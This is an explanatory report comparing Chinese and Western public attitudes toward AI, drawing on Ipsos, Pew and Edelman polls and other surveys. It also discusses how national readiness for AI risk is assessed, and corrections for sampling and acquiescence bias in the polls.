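# Public and expert views of AI in China and the West, and how national readiness for AI risk is assessed

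## What is being compared, and why it is hard to compare

People in China and the United States see artificial intelligence (AI) very differently. In a spring 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China said AI products excite them, compared with 33% in the United States. Their governments differ less in what they say they want. Both are pursuing more capable AI and stronger safeguards at once, according to *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, an October 2026 explainer from the US government broadcaster Voice of America.

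Comparing China and the West involves two questions: what the public and experts think of AI, and how well prepared each country is for it. These questions need separate evidence, because an enthusiastic public doesn't reliably indicate a well-prepared country, nor does a nervous public reliably indicate a government alert to danger. *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that emerging economies are more optimistic about AI products than rich ones but less prepared to adopt them.

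### Two kinds of readiness

Preparedness for AI includes both adoption readiness and risk readiness. Adoption readiness is how well placed a country is to use AI in its economy and public services. Risk readiness is how well placed it is to foresee, prevent, detect and respond to harm from AI.

Some of the best-known indexes measure how ready countries are to adopt AI. The AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation, and regulation and ethics. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, lists the 2023 scores as 0.771 for the United States, 0.698 for France and 0.635 for China. Regulation counts towards the score only as one of several conditions for successful adoption. The Government AI Readiness Index of the consultancy Oxford Insights measures how prepared governments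 are to use AI to improve public services, according to *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)* (2025). A country could score well on both indexes and still have no plan for a cyberattack carried out with AI.

Attempts to measure risk readiness are newer, and they differ in what they include. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) draws on research on natural disasters and divides readiness into three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a society to harm. Coping capacity is what the society can do immediately after a shock, and adaptive capacity is what it does over years to make shocks rarer or milder. For cyberattacks, a country's reliance on digital services would count towards vulnerability. Its supply of security professionals and how quickly its organisations install software fixes would count towards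 coping capacity, and its training of future specialists towards adaptive capacity. For a biological attack, the indicators instead include population health, stocks of medicines and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group is based mainly in Beijing, takes a narrower view. It defines "governance readiness" as how prepared a country is for the risks of the most capable AI, judged by publicly verifiable arrangements such as laws, institutions, standards, model evaluations and incident reporting. A country with excellent hospitals and hardly any AI rules would look better under the broader approach than under this one.

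In 2025, China's government did more to build institutions for AI adoption than for AI risk. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through the economy and society, which projects an adoption rate above 90% for AI applications and devices by 2030. Local governments also began to open AI development bureaus. The bureau in Guangzhou's Haizhu district, which has nearly 8,000 AI-related companies, started work in December with its own personnel, according to Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments*. In February, China had launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a national network that it presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that months later CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and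 no website in Chinese.

The contrast has limits, because some members of the CnAISDA coalition do test AI models, and China's internet regulator separately requires security assessments. On 9 October 2026, the Communist Party and the cabinet issued guidelines that provide for both the full rollout of AI Plus and systems for risk warning and emergency response, as Business Standard's *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026) reported. The rollout relies on a plan with targets and on local offices, but VOA notes that agencies have yet to work out standards, enforcement and companies' duties for the warning systems.

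### Ready for which risks?

A country is never ready for AI risk in general, because a measure that helps against one danger may do nothing about another. Unemployment insurance, for example, does not protect people from a pathogen. So it is useful to sort the risks into four groups.

Everyday harms are the fraud, biased decisions and disinformation that people already encounter. Job loss means AI replacing workers, or the fear that it will. Misuse by people is the deliberate use of AI for serious attacks, especially on computer systems or with chemical and biological weapons. Fraud is also deliberate, but it fits better with everyday harms because police, banks and consumer regulators handle it routinely. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily regain control of them. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, up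 to human extinction. The term refers to the size of the harm, so it is not a fifth group, and either misuse or loss of control could lead to it.

The World Internet Conference sorts the risks differently, into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, slow effects on society such as those on employment and education, and catastrophic and existential risks, which include loss of control. It judges that crime, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm, while the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The same difference in evidence applies to the four groups. Anyone assessing readiness for everyday harms can look at how institutions performed. Loss of control has far less of a record, so an assessor has to judge preparations for something that may take an unfamiliar form.

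One Chinese concern, that AI threatens the security of the country's political regime, fits none of the four groups. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security included it among six principal risks from AI in an essay published in September 2026. According to VOA, the official Chinese sense of AI safety covers politically sensitive content as well as cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. This complicates any count of safety rules, because Beijing would include a rule that keeps forbidden topics out of chatbots, which Washington regards as censorship and which adds little to readiness for the four groups above. However, the powers behind such rules also let the Chinese government impose nationwide requirements fairly quickly, and it could use them against other dangers.

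### Words that change their meaning

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Such models are already on sale. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, including what researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some writers do not distinguish the two terms. Gandhi and colleagues, for instance, use "advanced AI" for frontier general-purpose systems, which already exist.

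American official language about AI has become harder to interpret since 29 September 2026. On that day President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, and defined the new term as covering the same systems, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House used the new term for a web portal that answers questions about government services. The word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and federal agencies were still confused about the change in December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A pollster who asks Americans about superintelligence can no longer be sure whether they are thinking of existing AI or of that hypothetical intellect.

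### Who makes AI policy

In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the direction, partly through commissions of senior officials, and the State Council issues national plans. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, works under one of the party commissions and approves generative AI services. Ministries and commissions for industry, economic planning, science and security each oversee part of the field, and standards bodies write the technical documents, including an official catalogue of AI risks. The system is less unified than it looks from outside. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of both governments, Xi Jinping has spread responsibility for AI across several senior leaders. The agencies below them have overlapping mandates.

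In the United States, the president acts through executive orders and White House offices. The newest body, a task force under the director of national intelligence, reports to President Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It can recommend policy but cannot regulate. Congress can pass binding national laws but has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Federal agencies apply existing law in areas such as consumer protection, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. States write their own AI laws. Trump moved against these laws in December 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but an order cannot by itself repeal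 a state law, so Congress and the courts must settle the dispute.

Work within the American government is also scattered. An executive order of June 2026 provided for a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists six offices and agencies for that task, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency.

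The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. The people who know how to test frontier models lack the power to act on what they find, and that power often belongs to people without the skill. But the gap differs between the two countries. CAISI in the US is a government agency that evaluates models, while China's CnAISDA is a network that leaves testing to its members. A table that listed each simply as its country's "AI safety institute" would leave out the most important difference between them.

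"The West" raises a similar problem because it includes countries that differ from one another. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are more nervous and less excited about AI than people in other countries. On regulation, however, people distinguish Europe from the United States. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Europe and Britain are useful here mainly for checking explanations of American opinion. If Britons answer a question much as Americans do, an explanation based on something peculiar to American politics is probably wrong.

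### What each kind of evidence can answer

Even specialists' measures of readiness often disagree. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, reports average correlations of only 33–47% between the major rankings of AI readiness and governance, where 100% would mean that two rankings moved together perfectly. Some disagreement is expected, since an index of adoption should differ from an index of governance, but a country's place depends heavily on which ranking is used.

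There is also no agreed standard for how much readiness is enough. When Gandhi and colleagues tested their framework on Australia, they found specific gaps, such as in medical stockpiles, but could not say whether the country was adequately prepared. They had no defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries, and many of their data sources were themselves rankings. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries on 22 indicators but warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

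Secrecy also makes the comparison harder, because both assessments rely on public information. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom VOA quotes, believes that AI incidents in China may go unreported. A short list of known incidents could therefore mean that the systems are safe or that companies are not disclosing problems.

Each kind of evidence has to be considered separately. Opinion polls show what people are willing to tell a pollster about AI, which is only a starting point for comparing countries. Checking who answers the polls, how they use the answer scales and whether they hold back their real views can show how much of a gap like 83% against 33% reflects a real difference in opinion. Views on extreme risks also have to be considered separately, because someone who loves an AI shopping assistant may still fear that humans will lose control of AI. Surveys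 of experts show whether the people who build and study AI share the public's hopes and worries, but not who is right. Research into possible causes of the difference, such as economic experience or trust in government, can rule out some explanations more easily than it can prove one.

Indexes of national preparedness can compare many countries, but they combine unlike things into one number. Audits of institutions are more detailed and can establish which bodies and rules exist, who funds them and whether they have any power. The strongest evidence comes from cases in which a government had to act because workers feared for their jobs or an AI system had done damage, since only these cases show whether the arrangements worked. Such cases are few, and no two countries have faced the same one.

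## International opinion polls

In polls, people in China are far more positive about AI than people in the United States on nearly every general question. The gap is 50 percentage points for excitement about AI products and 26 for weekly use, but it almost disappears for fear of losing one's own job to AI. Most polls that include China reach only people who are online, which may leave out many poorer and rural residents.

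### Excitement and nervousness

Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026 for its yearly AI Monitor, which asks people whether they agree with a series of statements. In China, 83% agreed with "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited", compared with 33% in the United States. Fewer people in China (40%) than in the United States (64%) agreed that such products make them nervous. In China, 85% agreed that these products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States.

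Excitement and nervousness are separate statements, so a person can agree with both. In China the two shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% of respondents there said they were both excited and nervous. The American shares add up to 97%, so the two groups need not overlap. Across the 32 countries, people under 35 were the age group most likely to be excited (56%) and also to be nervous (52%).

The statements also refer to products and services, which many people probably take to mean things they can use or buy. Americans answer differently when asked about society. Most told Ipsos that AI's present effect on society is mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. They were also more likely than people in any other surveyed country to expect AI to make their national economy worse.

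The gap between China and the United States predates ChatGPT. In the 2022 Ipsos survey, 78% in China and 35% in the United States saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, according to *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI*, which compares those figures with a survey of Chinese university students. Stanford HAI puts China's rise between 2022 and 2025 at 9 points, which implies about 87% in 2025, so the 2026 figure of 85% looks like a levelling off or sampling noise. The American share rose by 3 points between 2022 and 2026. The share rose more in Germany (12 points), France (10) and Great Britain (5) between 2022 and 2025, though all three remained well behind the most optimistic Asian countries.

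The share of respondents who were nervous about AI, averaged across the surveyed countries, rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was 52% again in 2025. Ipsos notes that attitudes have hardly changed since that rise. The list of countries changes from year to year, so a difference of a point or two in the average means little.

Public First, a London consultancy, finds a sharper decline in positive feeling about AI in the West than Ipsos does. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, reports that the balance of positive over negative feeling in the United States fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. Among Britons aged 18 to 24, net positivity fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Both pollsters could be right, because people may find AI products about as useful as before while growing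 unhappier about AI as a whole. But the nearly flat Ipsos results for the United States are weak evidence that American opinion has not changed.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries, which did not include China. Pew asked respondents whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Between January and April 2025, it surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the poorer ones. In the United States, 5,023 members of a panel that Pew recruits at random from home addresses answered in June.

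Half of Americans were mainly concerned, tied with Italy for the highest share in the survey, and 10% were mainly excited. In Britain the figures were 39% and 13%, in France 35% and 15%, and in Germany 29% and 17%. More than half of Germans felt both equally. The share who were mainly excited did not exceed three in ten in any country. Pew's wording shows that mixed feelings are the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, whereas the Ipsos question alone could suggest a split between enthusiasts and pessimists. Pew has no figure for China, but it's quite possible that many respondents there would choose the middle option too.

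Age makes less difference to concern about AI in the United States than elsewhere. Among Americans, 47% of those under 35 and 54% of those aged 50 and over were mainly concerned. In Greece, the figures were 18% and 59%.

### Trust and everyday use

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the communications firm Edelman, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By that measure, 87% in China trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Fewer than 100 Chinese respondents expressed distrust, too few for Edelman to include them when it compared people who trust AI with people who don't.

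Trust in AI had risen since November 2023 by 9 points in China, 10 in Britain and 6 in Germany. The 2-point rise in the United States was smaller than the margin of error. Trust was also low among young Americans, at 40% of those aged 18 to 34, compared with 88% of the same age group in China.

However, many people who trust AI do not embrace its growing use. In China, 54% of respondents said they embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it. Since 87% trust AI, at least a third of Chinese respondents trusted it without embracing its growing use. In the United States, 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. The results were similar in Britain (18% and 46%) and Germany (16% and 42%), so American opinion on this question is ordinary for a rich Western country. Even among Americans who trust AI, only 43% embraced its growing use, a smaller share than among all Chinese respondents.

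Edelman also asked respondents to choose whether people like them were more likely to gain real advantages from generative AI or to be left behind. In every country except Brazil, the poorer respondents were, the more likely they were to expect to be left behind. In China, 36% of the poorest quarter and 21% of the richest quarter expected this, compared with 65% and 47% in the United States. Well-off Americans were thus more pessimistic about their own prospects than poor people in China. Each quarter contains only about 250 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, but the 11-point difference between these two groups is too large for that to explain.

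The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the widest of these surveys, also online, with 48,340 people in 47 countries. According to the legal and security website Lawfare, 69% of respondents in China and 35% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The American figure is close to the 38% in the latest Ipsos survey, but the Chinese figure is 16 points below the Ipsos result of 85%. Ipsos asked about "drawbacks", which may be a less worrying word than "risks", and the two samples differ, so it's hard to tell what caused the gap. Either way, the Chinese result seems to depend more than the American one on how the question is asked and who answers it.

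On use, all three surveys with comparable figures put China ahead:

- In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than 80% of employees in China regularly or semi-regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America, according to Stanford HAI.
- In the Edelman poll, 60% of employees in China used AI in their job at least weekly. The figure was 37% in both the United States and Britain, and 38% in Germany.
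- In a Morgan Stanley survey published in September 2026, 80% of respondents in China and 54% in the United States used AI at least once a week, at work or elsewhere.

Data from sources other than opinion polls make this lead less certain. Stanford HAI points out that population-wide data show more AI use in richer countries, the opposite of the pattern in the workplace survey. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that comparisons of AI adoption in the US and China give conflicting results depending on the survey and the criteria. Online polls in middle-income countries tend to reach people who already use AI. The Melbourne researchers say that the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. This partly answers the objection, but these controls cannot add people who were never online to the sample.

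The reasons light users give also differ between the two countries. Among people who use AI less than once a month, 70% of Americans and 43% of Chinese respondents told Edelman that they worried about their data or did not trust the technology. Far fewer said that they did not know where to start or were uncomfortable with something new (12% in the US and 15% in China).

### Jobs

Expectations about work are an exception to the general pattern. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 52% of workers in China thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% in the United States. Yet 55% in China expected AI to improve the job market, compared with 18% in the United States.

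In the 2025 Ipsos survey, a little over a third of respondents worldwide thought AI was very or somewhat likely to replace their job. The share was well above that in China and below it in the United States. Ipsos describes Americans as pessimistic about the job market but relatively calm about their own jobs. A Pew survey cited by Stanford HAI also found pessimism about jobs in general, with 64% of American adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years and only 5% expecting more.

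The Chinese answers are compatible, because a worker may expect to lose one job and find a better one, or may take "replace" to mean a change of duties. The answers also don't show whether people who expect AI to replace a job in five years dread the prospect or welcome it.

S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents in China and 45% in the United States agreed strongly or somewhat with the statement "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job." The surveys covered 2,500 American internet users in March 2025 and 1,000 Chinese internet users in June 2025, and the 2-point difference is within the margin of error.

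Fear is therefore about equally common in the two countries, but the expectation of being replaced is much more common in China. The wording probably explains some of the mismatch, since an American can fear losing a job to AI "someday" and still think it unlikely "within five years". The two firms also ran their surveys about a year apart, and S&P Global surveyed internet users in general rather than workers, so the figures can't be compared precisely.

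Older people were less afraid than younger people in the United States but more afraid in China. Americans aged 18 to 24 were the most afraid, with 55% agreeing, compared with 35% of the oldest group. In China, 55% of people aged 55 and over agreed. Only 9% of Chinese respondents aged 18 to 24 agreed strongly, compared with 22% of Americans that age.

Results from two other Asian countries suggest that fear of losing one's job to AI is largely separate from general concern about AI. South Korea had the smallest share of mainly concerned people in the Pew survey, at 16%, followed by India at 19%. But 67% of South Koreans and 68% of Indians told S&P Global Market Intelligence that they were afraid AI could eliminate their job. In India 32% agreed strongly, more than double the share in any of the other three countries. China's mix of excitement and job anxiety therefore seems less unusual than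 it does when compared with the United States alone.

Surveys inside China have found similar results. *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites a 2025 report on young people's worries in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. About 72% named high-quality employment and the impact of AI, which ranked second after the cost of housing and living. That item combines two worries, and young people in China had reason to worry about finding good work before AI became a factor. The bank Citi surveyed 1,800 people across Chinese age groups and city sizes about consumer AI products. Most users were both anxious about their jobs and hopeful about earning money through AI. Citi judged that disruption of the labour market was still largely theoretical.

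Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* warns against taking Chinese enthusiasm for AI as evidence of calm because, for people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside. The polls on jobs are compatible with that reading, and another Edelman result gives it some support. Among people who trust AI, 85% in China agreed that generative AI "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with 48% in the United States. Some of that difference may come from respondents who agree with almost any statement, and people can feel they have no choice without being afraid.

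Edelman asked people to choose whether business leaders are fully honest with employees about job cuts linked to generative AI. In the United States 70% said they are not, as did 69% in Britain, compared with 39% in China. Chinese workers may therefore expect more warning of such cuts than American or British workers who see the same risk of being replaced.

### Trust in regulators

In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the countries for which Stanford HAI gives figures. The average was 54%. Britain (39%), France (42%) and Germany (49%) were also below average, and Singapore was highest at 81%. The comparison has no figure for China.

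Whether Americans rank last in trust in their regulators depends on the question, though. In the same two weeks of spring 2025 as the Ipsos survey, Pew asked 3,605 Americans how much they trusted their country to regulate the use of AI effectively. Poushter and colleagues report that 44% had a lot of trust or some trust, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey, and 47% had little or none. Trust was lower in Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan than in the United States.

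Asking about "their country" instead of "their government" may partly explain this, because people can dislike the current government and still trust the courts and agencies. Germany's figure rises even more, from 49% to 70%. But Argentina's falls from 61% to 33%, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. It is safer to say that American trust is low for a rich country than to give the United States an exact world ranking.

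Party loyalty also affects Americans' answers. In the Pew survey, conducted while a Republican was president, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other respondents, so answers about AI regulation partly reflect opinions about who is in power.

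Despite low trust, more Americans fear too little AI regulation than too much. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, also reported by Stanford HAI, 41% feared that federal rules on AI would not go far enough, 27% feared that they would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Fear of too little regulation was more common in every state.

Pew found that people trusted the European Union more than the United States or China to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the EU and 34% distrusted it, compared with 37% and 48% for the United States and 27% and 60% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country, and only 13% of them trusted China. Germans trusted the EU (71%) far more than the United States (33%) or China (23%). The French trusted all three less than the Germans did, at 47%, 21% and 17%, and the British figures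 were 56%, 37% and 24%.

These answers probably have little to do with the rules themselves, since few people can have read another country's AI regulations. Poushter and colleagues found that in all 25 countries, people with a favourable view of China were more likely to trust it on AI. China did best in Africa and Southeast Asia. More people trusted it than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, and in Indonesia it had a 10-point lead over the United States.

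Neither survey measured what people in China think of their own AI regulators. Edelman polled in China but left government leaders off the Chinese list when it asked whom people trust to tell the truth about generative AI. The closest figure comes from a different question, on which 77% of respondents in China said they were comfortable with the government's own use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. People can be comfortable with their government using AI without believing that it can control the companies that make it.

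The table collects the main results, in percentages. A dash means that there is no comparable figure here for that country.

| Question | Poll | China | US | Britain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me excited | Ipsos, 2026 | 83 | 33 | – | – | – |
| AI products make me nervous | Ipsos, 2026 | 40 | 64 | – | – | – |
| More benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos, 2026 | 85 | 38 | – | – | – |
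| Benefits outweigh risks | Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 69 | 35 | – | – | – |
| More concerned than excited | Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | – | 50 | 39 | 29 | 35 |
| Trust AI | Edelman, 2025 | 87 | 32 | 36 | 39 | – |
| Embrace its growing use | Edelman, 2025 | 54 | 17 | 18 | 16 | – |
| Reject its growing use | Edelman, 2025 | 10 | 49 | 46 | 42 | – |
| Use AI at least weekly | Morgan Stanley, 2026 | 80 | 54 | – | – | – |
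| AI likely to replace my job within five years | Ipsos, 2026 | 52 | 25 | – | – | – |
| Afraid AI could someday eliminate my job | S&amp;P Global Market Intelligence, 2025 | 47 | 45 | – | – | – |
| AI will improve the job market | Ipsos, 2026 | 55 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly | Ipsos, 2025, in Stanford HAI | – | 31 | 39 | 49 | 42 |
| Trust own country to regulate AI effectively | Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | – | 44 | 57 | 70 | 47 |

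### Who people think is ahead

Many people outside China believe that it now leads in AI. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report it released in June 2026. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that respondents in 11 of those countries put China ahead of the United States in AI capability and innovation. These countries included Canada, Britain and France, where at least 40% took that view. In Germany, 23% thought the United States was ahead.

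Americans disagreed with most of the others. In the Public First poll, 51% of them put their own country ahead and 24% put China ahead. But within weeks, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that more Americans put China ahead. Of 3,488 adults who answered between 22 and 28 June, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the two about equal, and 33% were not sure.

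The polls may contradict each other partly because they offered different choices of answer. Half of Pew's respondents declined to name a leader, and a poll with fewer ways to decline would push some of them towards one country or the other. But that could only increase China's share, and Public First's share for China is 12 points lower than Pew's. So the two polls must also differ in whom they reached or in how people understood the question. Pew's random recruitment is a reason to give its result more weight. The most solid finding may be that a third weren't sure, because it suggests that many Americans have no firm view to measure.

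Believing that China leads in AI does not seem to make US leadership urgent for most Americans. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Republicans (54%) were more likely to say this than Democrats (34%).

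A reputation for capability does not bring trust either. Public First subtracted the share of people who distrust each country's AI models from the share who trust them. Chen reports that Japan came first at +22, the United States second at +16 and China tenth at −8. The Next Web adds that people trusted models from their own country most, and that Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Most of those who said they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

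GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third of respondents in the same poll ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Public First did not poll in China, so its results show how people in other countries view Chinese AI, but not how people in China rate their own models or American ones.

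## Whether the polls measure the same thing in both countries

Part of the 50-point gap in excitement about AI products comes from the way pollsters measure it. Their Chinese samples leave out many poorer and rural people, Chinese respondents may agree with statements more readily than Americans do, and some may hide views they think the government would dislike. Plausible corrections for these problems reduce the gap to roughly 15 to 35 points. People in China still seem more enthusiastic about AI, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the polls suggest.

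### Who answers the polls

The best polls use a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) surveyed 2,015 American adults from a panel recruited through randomly drawn home addresses, which makes the panel less likely to be full of people who sought it out. Most polls in China instead use online panels of volunteers.

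Ipsos considers its American sample representative of the population, but says its sample in mainland China is more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Such people probably have more contact with AI. In surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, younger and more educated city residents paid more attention to AI and had more contact with AI products (Yang and Zhang, 2024, *Cognition and Empowerment*).

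A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the Ipsos sample speaks for a share *s* of Chinese adults, and that *r* per cent of all other adults are excited about AI products. Then:

national figure = *s* × 83 + (1 − *s*) × *r*

For example, if the sample represented 60% of Chinese adults and only 40% of the rest were excited, the national figure would be 0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 40 = 66%, and the gap with the United States would shrink from 50 points to 33. If none of the rest were excited, the figure would be 50%, still above the American 33%. For the gap to vanish, the sample would have to represent only about 40% of adults, with none of the others excited.

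These shares are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. It is absurd to assume that no one outside the group the sample represents is excited, but 40% is not an absurdly low value for *s*. The cities that the Academy's surveys are meant to represent have about 560 million people, roughly 40% of China's population. If the Ipsos sample represented only people like these city residents, and 40% of everyone else were excited, the national figure would be 57%.

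Weighting the answers by age and education helps only partly, because even the older or less educated people on a panel volunteered for online surveys and may be unusually comfortable with technology.

The Academy's surveys offer a partial check from inside China, though they are not probability samples either. The researchers chose 20 cities and filled quotas of adult internet users there, surveying 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, which Yang and Zhang converted into scores out of 100, so the results are average scores, not percentages of people.

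Agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell between the two surveys, and agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points. Attention to AI as a topic fell from 67.5 to 59.8. Optimism fell and worry rose among both younger and older people, and among people with and without a degree. Ipsos recorded rising optimism in China between 2022 and 2025, but its surveys cover different years and ask different questions from these two, so both results could be right.

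People over 35 and people without a degree were more anxious about failing to keep up with technology, and people without a degree are underrepresented in the Ipsos sample. This supports correcting the Chinese figure downwards, but it doesn't show by how much, because even the less educated people in these surveys lived in cities and used the internet.

An older survey, the 2019 World Risk Poll, did use probability samples. Gallup ran it for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. People in China were much more likely to expect AI to help than to harm, while North Americans were divided. The poll predates ChatGPT, so it can't measure today's gap, but its results make it unlikely that online panels created the whole gap.

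### A habit of agreeing

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a survey statement whatever it says. It could affect the Ipsos results, which come from statements that people accept or reject. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect is around 10%. Acquiescence would distort comparisons between countries only if its strength varies between them. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European survey answers, cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

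Two statements in the 2026 Ipsos survey look like a test of whether the polls measure the same thing in both countries. In China, 79% of respondents agreed with "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway" and 52% agreed with "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work". The shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% agreed with both. In the United States, the shares were 49% and 23%. They add up to 72%, so there may have been no respondents who agreed with both, and at least 28% agreed with neither.

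The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Someone may accept a translation app's output unchecked and still doubt a chatbot's medical advice, and the word "always" makes the first statement easy to accept. Both statements also assume that the respondent uses AI tools. An American who never uses them has little reason to agree with either, so part of the difference between 131% and 72% reflects wider use in China. Still, it is unlikely that nearly a third of Chinese respondents had such distinctions in mind, and some were probably agreeing out of habit.

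The statements about excitement and nervousness make a better test, since a habit of agreeing should raise agreement with both. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) reports a similar pattern among its 128 Japanese participants, who gave higher ratings than participants in Argentina and Italy to positive and negative descriptions alike. Their average rating was 2.70 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy.

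China's answers to Ipsos don't follow this pattern. Far more people in China than in the US say they are excited about AI, but the share who say they are nervous is 24 points lower (40% against 64%). India (79% excited, 63% nervous) and Thailand (77% excited, 61% nervous) come closer to the pattern. If people in China do agree more readily with everything, fewer than 40% are truly nervous, and the real difference in nervousness between the two countries is larger than the polls show.

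We can roughly correct for acquiescence by assuming that it adds the same number of points to both Chinese shares and nothing to the American ones, and that without it the two shares would have the same sum in both countries. The Chinese sum of 123 exceeds the American sum of 97 by 26 points, or 13 for each statement. Subtracting 13 points from each Chinese share leaves 70% excited and 27% nervous. The gap in excitement then falls from 50 points to 37, and the gap in nervousness grows from 24 points to 37.

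The same calculation for the two statements about trusting AI tools gives a correction of about 30 points, which would reduce the gap in excitement to 20 points. That correction is too large, because part of it reflects wider use of AI rather than acquiescence. The 13-point correction may also be too large, since some people really are both excited and nervous.

Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese respondents are more prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, a review, reports growing evidence that collectivist cultures, including those of Asia, are more prone to it, and also links these cultures to a preference for the middle of the scale. However, *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* checked for acquiescence by comparing Chinese and Western answers to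 several psychological questionnaires, and found no general tendency for the Chinese scores to be higher. For example, Chinese participants agreed more with statements about reacting aggressively to provocation but less with statements about planned aggression. Those questionnaires ask people about themselves, so the result may not hold for opinions about technology.

If Chinese respondents prefer the middle of the scale, that would, if anything, make their trust in AI look lower than it is. On Edelman's nine-point scale, a respondent who chose five, the midpoint, instead of six would not count as trusting AI.

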